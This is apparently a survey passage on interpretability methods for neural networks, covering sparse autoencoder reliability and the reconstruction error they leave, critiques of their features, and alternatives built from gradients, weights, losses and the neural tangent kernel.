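Although the unstable directions differed between runs, together they spanned similar subspaces. Similarly, a Gram matrix with two equal eigenvalues determines the plane spanned by the corresponding eigenvectors, but not the individual eigenvectors. To test whether SAEs can have the same ambiguity, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The researchers don't claim that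 this ambiguity explains every unstable latent in a real model. Where it does explain the instability, the subspace is a better candidate than any one latent in it.

Like the seed, the amount of training data affects which latents an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. The reconstruction at 50 million was already very close to the reference, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary would stay the same with more data. The paper also proves that dictionaries trained on more and more data will agree under certain conditions, but one condition is that every optimal solution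 contains the same features, and it is in doubt whether that holds.

The choice of training activations also matters. Choosing points far apart gave latents with better descriptions in 79% of comparisons, while choosing points at random kept the reconstruction closer to the reference. A researcher who wants readable candidates would need different training data from one who wants an accurate account of typical activations.

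### What the dictionary leaves out

Even the best SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, and earlier work found that the error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. If e = x − x̂ is the error on an activation vector x, they looked for the matrix B that makes Bx the best prediction of e. This splits the error into two parts:

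e = Bx + r.

They fitted B on 150,000 activation vectors and tested it on 97,000 others. Bx accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. If the errors were random, Bx would not predict them, so this result suggests that there are whole subspaces the SAE mostly fails to learn.

Larger dictionaries reduced Bx. But in the middle layers, at a fixed level of sparsity, r stayed about the same across dictionaries whose sizes differed by orders of magnitude. If the trend continues, adding latents will never remove r. A more powerful encoder lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left r almost unchanged.

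The remainder affects the network's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either Bx or r to the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into the network, each part reduced the damage to the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. So explaining a behaviour with SAE latents alone leaves out activity that contributes to it.

It is less clear what r contains. New SAEs trained on r left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for those trained on Bx. The latents from r were also about five percentage points less interpretable. This fits the view that r contains fewer features of the kind SAEs are designed to find, but the gaps are small and don't show what else is in r.

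### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

SAEs have been disappointing in practical tests where a simpler method was available. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary ones, such as logistic regression, under difficult conditions. The SAE classifiers did worse on average. They sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a group of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

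At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. SAEs again did worse than linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

These experiments compare methods on concepts for which the researcher already has labels. Probes should do well in that setting, but it differs from that of a researcher who doesn't know what to look for. SAEs have had more success as a tool for exploration. Leask and colleagues list studies that used them to work out what attention heads in GPT-2 do and to rediscover a known GPT-2 circuit that picks which of two people named earlier in a sentence should be named next. A group of GPT-2 latents also revealed that the model represents the days of the week on a circle.

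SAEs may also come to need less training data. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 1% of the usual amount often came close to the reference in tests of whether a single latent can pick out a given concept. SAEs can also be made more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents that recurred across many runs, used them to initialize a new SAE and trained it briefly. The new SAE was more stable and reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

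It is harder to measure whether SAEs find the right features, because nobody has a list of the right features for a real network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered most of the features in their artificial data, so the results depend heavily on how the researcher constructs the data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and finds that differences in assumptions, goals and experimental settings make it harder to reach an overall verdict. It seems fair to treat a latent as a candidate worth testing, and a dictionary as one of many possible lists of candidates.

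### Features of the activations and features of the model

A dictionary could be complete and identical in every run and still describe features that the model doesn't use. Critics of methods that look at one layer in isolation distinguish features of the activations, which account for the statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which its computations use. A good set of activation features gives the shortest description of the activations, while a good set of model features gives the simplest diagram of how each quantity in the network affects the next. Four examples show how the two kinds of features can differ.

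**Activations can contain patterns that the network doesn't use.** Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and computes x + 2y. Every point (x, y) in the data happens to lie on a circle, but nothing in the network depends on this. An SAE can reconstruct the activations well by giving each arc of the circle its own latent. These latents describe the data correctly, but not how the network computes its output. Real text contains a huge number of such regularities. No network of limited size can use them all, but many still show up in the activations because activations are computed from the text.

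Defenders of SAEs reply that a researcher can filter out unused structure by measuring each candidate's indirect effect on the output. This removes candidates that have no effect, but most of the arc latents would pass, because pushing the activations along the direction of almost any arc changes x + 2y. Any direction that merely overlaps with one the network uses would also pass. A sharper test is to move the point off the circle and check whether the output is still x + 2y, but a researcher must already suspect that the circle is irrelevant to think of it.

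**An SAE can divide a quantity differently from the way the network does.** Suppose a layer represents a token's position in a text, which changes gradually, as a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents, while later layers treat it as 100 directions. With 1,000 positions, each latent could cover two. The later layers might have a separate direction for each of the first 50 positions and use the other 50 directions for blocks of 19 positions each. The SAE would then merge positions 1 and 2, which the later layers distinguish, and split each block into about ten pieces, which the later layers treat alike.

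Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that SAEs can cover a curved concept with latents that each respond to a small region, or capture it with a compact group of directions whose combinations contain the whole curve. In either case, the training loss has no term for how later layers divide the curve, so it gives no reason to expect the SAE to divide it the same way.

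Defenders of SAEs reply that a readable description at another level of abstraction may be enough. A researcher could still learn from the 500 latents that the layer encodes position, and could study later layers to see which latents belong together. Critics answer that the same defence would apply to neurons. The raw activations contain everything the network uses, with no reconstruction error, and a researcher could in principle work out the rest from later layers. The decomposition was supposed to find the right grouping. Defenders can fairly say that SAE latents are often easier to read than neurons. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know what information is present, but not for someone who wants to follow the computation step by step.

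**An SAE can learn combinations instead of their parts.** Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can reconstruct the activations perfectly with one latent for each combination, or with one each for blue, red, square and circle. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations because they need only one active latent at a time instead of two.

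The older penalty on the sum of activations is also lower for a combined latent. If colour and shape each have strength 1 along perpendicular directions, the penalty for the factored dictionary is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent for "blue square" points halfway between the two directions and needs an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41, and changing λ doesn't reverse the order.

Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. If k colours and k shapes could be present at once, a dictionary with a latent for each colour-shape pair would have k² latents active, while one with a latent for each colour and each shape would have 2k. With k = 3, that is nine active latents against six, so sparsity would favour separate latents for colours and shapes. But which latents the SAE learns still depends on which description is sparser, and the network may use the other one.

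Whether a dictionary has latents for combinations, such as "red square", or for single properties, such as "red", matters more as the number of combinations grows. With only four combinations, a researcher can recover "red" by seeing that a later layer that reads only colour responds in the same way to "red square" and "red circle". With 50 colours and 50 shapes, there would be 2,500 latents instead of 100, and the simple rule that relates them would be hard to see. The critics again argue that the activations alone can't show which description the network uses. A researcher could build a preference for factored dictionaries into the SAE, but would have to know in advance that it was appropriate.

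**By-products of a calculation.** Suppose an MLP with ten neurons takes a number x and approximates x², and the next layer reads the result along one direction. The other nine perpendicular directions are by-products, because the next layer doesn't use them. A version with three neurons shows what they can look like. Let the neurons compute x, x − 1 and x − 2, with negative values set to zero. For whole numbers from 0 to 3, adding the neurons with weights 1, 2 and 2 gives exactly x²:

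| x | Neuron activations | Used direction: weights (1, 2, 2) | Unused direction: weights (0, 1, −1) | Top PCA direction: weights (0.78, 0.57, 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 2.13 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 1 | 3.74 |

The unused direction is a perfect detector for "x is at least 2". It is easy to describe and predicts new cases correctly, but the next layer doesn't use it. PCA doesn't find x² either. Its top direction gives the most weight to the first neuron, which counts least in the calculation. Even so, the cosine similarity between the PCA direction and the used one is 0.81, which would count as a match under the 0.7 threshold in the seed studies.

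In this case, looking at the next layer's weights solves the problem, because they contain only one direction. The critics accept this but point out that a real layer may perform many calculations at once. They imagine 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions, each of which needs ten neurons. The sets of neurons would have to overlap, and the weights would no longer contain one clean direction for each function. An SAE might return many latents that are active whenever the network computes x². These would look related to the task but wouldn't match the quantity the network passes on.

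Defenders reply that such latents are still correct in a useful sense, since they are active on the right inputs. They add that methods trained on a layer's inputs and outputs might find x² itself. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists several alternatives to the standard SAE, including transcoders, which imitate an MLP, and crosscoders, which can learn one dictionary for several layers. These use more information about the network, but they don't solve every problem. If an MLP only rotates the circle of points from the earlier example, the circle is present in both its inputs and its outputs, and a dictionary fitted to both can still divide it into arcs.

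According to the replies, SAEs can therefore still supply readable candidates, but a researcher needs to look beyond the layer to know which ones the network uses. That information can come from gradients or weights, and researchers can use it while choosing candidates instead of only when testing them.

### Doubts about discrete features

The four examples assume that a network has a definite set of features to find. Lewis Smith, first author of the DeepMind report on harmful prompts, doubts this. Engels and colleagues cite him for the view that the evidence supports only a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction stands for something a person can understand. A large enough catalogue of features would then completely describe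 the network.

Concepts have no natural smallest size. "Dog" can be divided into breeds, and each breed into smaller groups. A dictionary can always grow by dividing its latents further, until it has one for every example in the data. A dictionary that large would reconstruct those examples perfectly but wouldn't explain anything.

A network might also use quantities that don't correspond to any property of the input. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. If a network had something similar, the text on which it was active wouldn't reveal its purpose. In other cases there may be no single quantity that explains what the network does. A chess program can rate one move above another because it has compared thousands of possible continuations. It stores the rating as a number, but the reasons for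 it are spread over the whole search.

A feature can also identify something the network does that still needs explaining. A latent that is active on Arabic text shows that the network has recognised Arabic, but not whether it did so from the alphabet or the grammar.

Some evidence supports the strong hypothesis. Researchers have found many directions with clear meanings and have changed models' behaviour by editing them. Engels and colleagues also found that a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries predicts its squared length almost perfectly, as one would expect if the vector were a sum of many separate features. Suppose x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where the directions d have length one and are nearly perpendicular. Then ‖x‖² is about a₁² + a₂² + …. If each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength c, then a² = ca, so the sum of squares becomes a weighted sum of the strengths.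 Each strength is roughly the dot product of x with that feature's direction, so ‖x‖² is roughly a weighted sum of the entries of x. The result is therefore compatible with the strong hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out other structures that would pass the same test.

The disagreement matters most to someone who wants to show that a network lacks a certain feature. If a researcher finds a latent for deception and confirms that changing it makes the model more or less honest, that is useful evidence even under the weak hypothesis. But a dictionary with no such latent proves little, because the model could deceive people without a separate direction for deception.

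## Taking candidates from gradients, weights and the loss

In the example of an MLP that computes x², the next layer reads a single direction in the activations. Neither PCA nor a sparse autoencoder is designed to find that direction, but the gradients contain it. In the three-neuron version, the output is a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃, so its gradient with respect to the hidden activations is (1, 2, 2) on every input. With ten neurons, the gradient is the list of ten output weights, again the same for every x. If later layers apply another function to the result, the gradient becomes this list multiplied by that function's slope. All the gradients still lie along the direction the next layer reads, so PCA on the gradients finds it.

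### Principal components of gradients

To run PCA on gradients, a researcher picks an output number, computes its gradient g(x) with respect to a layer's activations on N inputs, and forms the matrix

G = (1/N) Σ g(x)g(x)ᵀ.

The top eigenvectors of G are the directions along which a small change has the largest average squared effect on the output. The gradients need to stay uncentred because subtracting their average can remove these directions. For example, if every gradient is (1, 2, 2), subtracting the average leaves only zeros.

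This also works for the network that computes x + 2y on points that happen to lie on a circle. The gradient is (1, 2) everywhere, so the circle does not affect G.

PCA on gradients does less well when later layers read several directions. Suppose one output reads (1, 0), another reads (0.6, 0.8), and both have equal weight. The top eigenvector of the combined matrix is (0.89, 0.45), which is halfway between the two directions and isn't read by either output. Like PCA on activations, the method also can't list features in superposition.

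Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues call G the average gradient outer product, and use it to explain how networks learn features in the first place. They take gradients with respect to the numbers that enter a layer, and propose that training brings WᵀW into rough proportion with G, where W is the layer's weight matrix. A network with one hidden layer shows why this is plausible. If f(x) = a·σ(Wx), the gradient is Wᵀs(x), where s(x) lists each hidden neuron's output weight times its slope on that input. Therefore

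G = WᵀMW, where M is the average of s(x)s(x)ᵀ.

If the hidden neurons have similar influence and the products of different neurons' entries in s(x) average out to zero, M is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and G is roughly proportional to WᵀW. A researcher could then use the layer's weights to find the directions that matter most to it. But the proposal describes the matrix as a whole, and individual eigenvectors may not be interpretable.

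### Combining activations with gradients

A large gradient along some direction has no practical importance if the activations never vary along it. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, use both kinds of information. They assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which is a simpler possibility than superposition and which they wanted to test. Their method works as follows:

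1. Run PCA on the activations in each layer, discard directions with almost no variance, and rescale the others to a variance of 1.
2. Start at the last layer and work backwards. On every input, compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer's rescaled activations.
3. Stack the Jacobians from all inputs into one tall matrix and take its singular value decomposition. Each right singular vector is a direction in the current layer, and its singular value measures its effect on the next layer.
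4. Discard directions with singular values near zero, and multiply the others by their singular values.

Because of the rescaling, a direction's score depends on both the gradient and how much the activations vary along it. For example, PCA ranks a direction with a standard deviation of 10 and no effect on the next layer above an independent direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a slope of 2. The Local Interaction Basis gives them scores of 0 and 1, respectively. In the three-neuron network, the method keeps exactly one feature, x² minus its average, up to scale.

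Bushnaq and colleagues also hoped that features chosen this way would interact sparsely, so that each depends on only a few features in the previous layer. The singular vectors always give the sparsest interactions for a single input, but Bushnaq and colleagues had no proof that the same is true across a whole dataset.

The Local Interaction Basis was first tested on five small transformers that add whole numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. Such networks are known to represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. In the middle layer, across the five networks, PCA returned about 14 directions that seemed irrelevant to the output, while the Local Interaction Basis returned 3. However, PCA isolated single frequencies equally well or slightly better in four of the five networks.

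The best result came from small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are six animals and four vehicles. In each layer, the method found one direction that separates animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. The direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, meaning it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other 93.2% of the time, compared with 0.946 for the full model's output. Setting each image's value along the direction to the average for its true group raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This edit gives the network part of the answer, so some improvement is unsurprising, but it could help only if later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

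The results on GPT-2 Small were poor. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. The others were mostly hard to interpret, and PCA gave very similar results. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form does not apply to large language models, and found sparse autoencoder features subjectively easier to understand. If language models do use superposition, a method limited to one perpendicular set of directions would probably work poorly, though the experiment can't show that this was the cause.

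### Directions that make a word more likely

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses Jacobians for a narrower purpose, to find directions that dispose a model to produce a particular word, now or later in the text. Its method, the Jacobian lens, averages the Jacobian from a layer's residual stream to the final one over positions and 1,000 prompts, then multiplies the average by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. This gives one direction per token in the vocabulary, so each candidate is already labeled with a token. Because the lens averages the Jacobians themselves, not their squares as in G, effects that raise a word's score in some contexts and lower it in others cancel out, leaving a general disposition to produce the word.

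One experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, bears on whether to trust variance. The researchers built a vector for each of many concepts from the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They split each vector into its best approximation from 16 lens directions and the remainder. The lens part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped one part of that item's vector for the same part of another item's. Swapping the lens parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders at the same strength.

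The lens picks directions by their effect on words, so we should expect them to change words. But ranking by variance would have put the most influential part of these vectors last. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are noisy in about the first third of the model's layers.

### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

All of these methods need data, and a different dataset can give different directions. The weights of a network don't depend on which inputs a researcher picks afterwards. In an ordinary MLP, though, the nonlinear function makes it hard to tell from the weights which combinations of inputs matter. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the difficulty by changing the architecture. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each hidden neuron and multiplies them:

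hidden neuron a = (w_a·x)(v_a·x).

Any weighted combination of these neurons has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that a researcher can calculate from the weights. If Q has eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, then

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + ….

This rewrites the layer's calculation exactly, and each term depends on only one input direction. Each term is a candidate feature, though a quadratic one.

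The simplest case is an output equal to x₁x₂, which acts as an AND gate when both inputs are 0 or 1. Here Q has eigenvalues ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If only x₁ is present, the two terms cancel. If both inputs are present, the second term is zero and the output is 1. The decomposition is correct, but neither eigenvector is x₁ or x₂, so a researcher has to look at both eigenvectors together to recognise the gate.

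Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. One output feature is active on negations such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words. It has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), and its main inputs are features for negation and for negative sentiment. When both kinds are present, the layer flips the sentiment from "bad" to "good". Values computed from the two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit. Across three language models, though, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 with most output features, measured where the feature was active.

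Their clearest evidence comes from classifiers for handwritten digits, where the top eigenvectors for each digit looked like strokes of that digit or like a typical example of it. When they retrained the classifier from scratch, the new top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with the earlier ones, depending on the size of the model. Retraining the classifier is a harder test than running a sparse autoencoder twice on the same network. For a fixed bilinear layer and output direction, computing the eigenvectors involves no random seed, and they are unique unless eigenvalues tie.

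They also tried a puzzle with a known answer, in which a network must decide whether an image resembles a hidden target image or its negative. A single eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was a picture of the target. Earlier solvers had needed several methods and knowledge of the dataset, but they worked on the original network. Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear network, an architecture that suits this task because (e·x)², where e is the eigenvector and x is the input image, is large when x resembles either the target or its negative.

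The method's main weakness is that someone must supply the output directions. In a shallow classifier, these are the directions for the classes. For the language models, Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, so the method again depends on data and training. Another weakness is that most existing language models don't use bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues report that these layers perform only slightly worse than the usual kind, so a developer could adopt them in a new model.

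### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary architectures. It splits the weights themselves into simple parts, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a complete language model, if a small one. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum

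W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term uvᵀ, called a subcomponent, reads the activations along v and writes the result along u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Adding the remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the matrix, and training keeps Δ small.

A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, estimates how much each one matters at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of subcomponents with low estimates is partly or fully removed. For example, if two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to some output, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once could miss their importance. Removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so both count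 as important under the stricter requirement. Checking every combination is infeasible, so VPD tries random ones and also searches for the one that changes the output most, which is the "adversarial" part.

This rule also discourages the method from splitting features into finer and finer pieces, which sparse autoencoders do. Suppose a matrix copies whatever lies in some plane. A decomposition could cover the plane with four subcomponents whose directions are 45 degrees apart, and mark only one as important on each input. It would copy inputs along those four directions correctly. But turning on all four subcomponents at once would make the output twice the correct size, so the random and adversarial tests would penalise the split.

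Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available to VPD eightfold. VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them each time, while transcoders used nearly all the entries they were given. This is an advantage over methods in which the researcher's choice of dictionary size determines how finely the list of candidates is divided.

The main test of VPD used a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back, into 9,972 subcomponents that were in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position. The table gives the model's loss when it runs on the subcomponents without Δ, and the fraction of its original training that the model had completed when its loss was the same.

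| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The losses look close, but the last column shows how much of the model's ability each one represents. In the adversarial tests, a 20-step search for a damaging combination moved the output probabilities by a divergence of 0.83, and a 160-step search moved them by 25. The claim that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination therefore holds only approximately, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

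The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. Shown several texts on which a subcomponent mattered and one on which it didn't, a language model picked out the odd one about as often as it did for latents, once importance values below 0.1 were ignored. VPD also reproduced the model's behaviour with fewer active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when the training objectives were matched.

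VPD's results on attention are harder to get with other methods. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing this query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. A researcher using single heads as the unit would have found several heads that each produced part of this behavior.

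The researcher must still set the weights of the five terms in the training loss, and Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that their choices are optimal. Some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activations pointed along v or against it. Each subcomponent also gives two candidate features, the strength of its response to the activations and its estimated importance. These can differ, because later layers may cancel a strong response before it affects the output.

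### Comparing inputs by their losses

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, start from changes to the weights without first splitting the weights up. If many small changes to a network's weights tend to raise or lower its loss on two inputs together, the network probably processes those inputs in a similar way. The loss kernel is the covariance of the two losses under such changes:

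K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)],

where ℓ(z; w) is the loss on example z with weights w. The weights come from a random distribution around the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2).

The first factor favours weights with a low total training loss L, and the second favours weights near the original ones.

The preference for low loss comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different settings of the weights give the same function. For example, in a network whose neurons set negative numbers to zero, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. The size of a single weight or gradient may therefore be an accident of training. Adam and colleagues instead study how the network behaves over a region of nearly equivalent weights.

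A network with two weights illustrates what the kernel detects. Suppose the loss is (w₁ − 1)² on one kind of input and (w₂ − 1)² on another, so each weight affects the loss on only one kind. Two inputs of the same kind then have positive covariance, and inputs of different kinds have zero covariance.

Adam and colleagues checked this prediction on a transformer that does both addition and division modulo 97. They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs. Covariances between addition and division inputs clustered narrowly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. A map of the similarities showed one cluster for each task and a small third one for divisions of zero. The two tasks used separate vocabularies to encourage separate mechanisms. This also gave them different token vectors from the start, so the result is weaker evidence that the kernel would separate two calculations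 on the same inputs.

They then applied the kernel to 10,000 photographs and Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Images that were similar under the kernel often shared a texture, shape or colour, and the larger groups followed the standard hierarchy of the classes, with animals separated from objects. During training, this broad division appeared before finer groups such as dogs.

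The output is a similarity score for each pair of inputs rather than a list of directions, so a researcher still has to extract candidate features from the matrix of scores, for example by taking eigenvectors or forming clusters. The researcher also has to choose β and γ, which set how far the weights can move.

For very small changes of equal size in every weight, K(z, z′) is roughly proportional to the inner product of the two losses' gradients with respect to the weights. It therefore closely resembles the neural tangent kernel, which uses gradients of the output. The two differ most on examples that the network fits perfectly, where the gradient of the loss is zero but the gradient of the output can still be large. On those examples, the loss kernel depends on curvature and larger changes to the weights.

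### What the methods need, and whether they agree

None of these methods needs examples labelled with the feature of interest, but each needs something else.

| Method | What it returns | What the researcher supplies | Network | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on gradients | Perpendicular directions in a layer | Inputs and an output to differentiate | Any with gradients | One backward pass per input and output |
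| Local Interaction Basis | Perpendicular directions in rescaled activations, ranked by effect on the next layer | Inputs | MLPs and transformers | Jacobians between layers |
| Jacobian lens | One direction per vocabulary token | Text | Language models | Jacobians from each layer to the last |
| Bilinear eigenvectors | Squared readings along input directions | Output directions | Bilinear layers only | Small for the eigenvectors; a new model if none exists |
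| Parameter decomposition | Simple parts of weight matrices | Inputs and settings for five loss terms | Any in principle | Training the decomposition |
| Loss kernel | A similarity score per pair of inputs | Inputs with correct answers | Any with a loss | Losses under many sampled weights |

These experiments were mostly not designed to test whether different methods give the same features for the same network. The closest they come to a shared task is modular arithmetic. The Local Interaction Basis was tested on addition modulo 113 and the loss kernel on addition and division modulo 97, while Lin tested the tangent kernel on addition modulo 29. The networks differ in more than the modulus, so success on each doesn't show that the methods would give the same directions.

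The agreement between bilinear eigenvectors and sparse autoencoder latents also doesn't show that a search of the weights found the latents independently, because Pearce and colleagues used the autoencoder's directions to build Q. The full set of eigenvectors therefore had to reproduce the layer's contribution along those directions, and the correlations show only that a few of them are enough to approximate it. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on sparsity, accuracy and readability, but two methods could score equally on all three and still return different candidate features.

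Some of the methods do share a theoretical basis. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) relates both the loss kernel and the theory behind the Local Interaction Basis to the geometry of weights that fit the data equally well. According to the paper, the theory removes redundancy among a layer's activations and among its gradients. It also identifies redundancy among neurons that are active on the same inputs, but doesn't remove it. The loss kernel samples the low-loss region directly, so it can detect any kind of redundancy. The two methods could therefore give different results for the same network even if both worked as intended.

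## Building candidates from the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares two inputs by taking the inner product of the network's output gradients with respect to its weights at those inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 to study how networks train. For very wide networks, it leads to an explicit formula for the function that training produces. Lin looked to the NTK for candidate features because, according to her, no other current theory of deep learning except its close relatives provides such a formula.

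### What one training step changes

Take a network with a single output f(x). If each weight w_μ changes by a small amount dw_μ, then to first order

change in f(x) ≈ Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂w_μ) dw_μ.

In gradient descent, the training errors determine how the weights change. Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors, y_α is the target for training input x_α, and η is the learning rate. Then

dw_μ = −η Σ_α (f(x_α) − y_α) ∂f(x_α)/∂w_μ.

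Substituting this into the first formula gives

change in f(x) ≈ −η Σ_α K(x, x_α)(f(x_α) − y_α), where

K(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂w_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂w_μ).

K is the NTK. It measures how far a step that corrects the error on x′ also moves the output on x.

A network with three weights is small enough to check by hand. Let f(x) = v(w·x), where x has two coordinates, v = 1 and w = (1, 0). The network outputs x₁, whatever the value of x₂. Its gradient with respect to (v, w₁, w₂) is (x₁, x₁, x₂).

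| Input | Output | Gradient | K with A | K with B | K with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B = (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C = (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose we train on C alone, with a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The kernel predicts that the outputs on A, B and C will rise by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The actual step changes v to 1.1 and w to (1.1, 0.1), so the outputs rise by 0.21, 0.11 and 0.32. The differences come from the higher-order terms that the expansion leaves out.

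### From one step to a trained network

If K stayed the same throughout training, each step would multiply the list of training errors by the same matrix, I − ηK, so the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ would be multiplied by 1 − ηλ. In the example, the eigenvalues are 4.73, 1.27 and 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps would leave 0.2% of the error along the top eigenvector and 26% along the next. The error along the last one would never shrink, because this network's output on C always equals the sum of its outputs on A and B.

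The steps form a geometric series. If the network starts with an output of zero everywhere and K has an inverse, the series adds up to

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets. This is kernel regression, which predicts the output for x from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs.

The formula holds only if the kernel stays constant during training. The kernel depends on the gradients, which depend on the weights, so the weights must barely move. Researchers call this the lazy regime. A network approaches it when it is much wider than it is deep and its initial weights scale as 1/√width. Suppose 10,000 neurons feed the output through weights of about 0.01. The training signal reaches each neuron through one of those weights, so a step changes each neuron's activation by about 0.01. But 10,000 changes of 0.01, each multiplied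 by a weight of 0.01, can add up to a change of 1 in the output. The network therefore learns its task while every neuron computes almost the same function as before.

### The objection about feature learning

The lazy regime seems a strange place to look for learned features. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that anything like a car detector would have to be present in the random initial network, which is extremely unlikely for a complex function. (GP stands for Gaussian process, a related statistical model.) Canatar and Pehlevan also write in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that representation learning does not occur in this regime.

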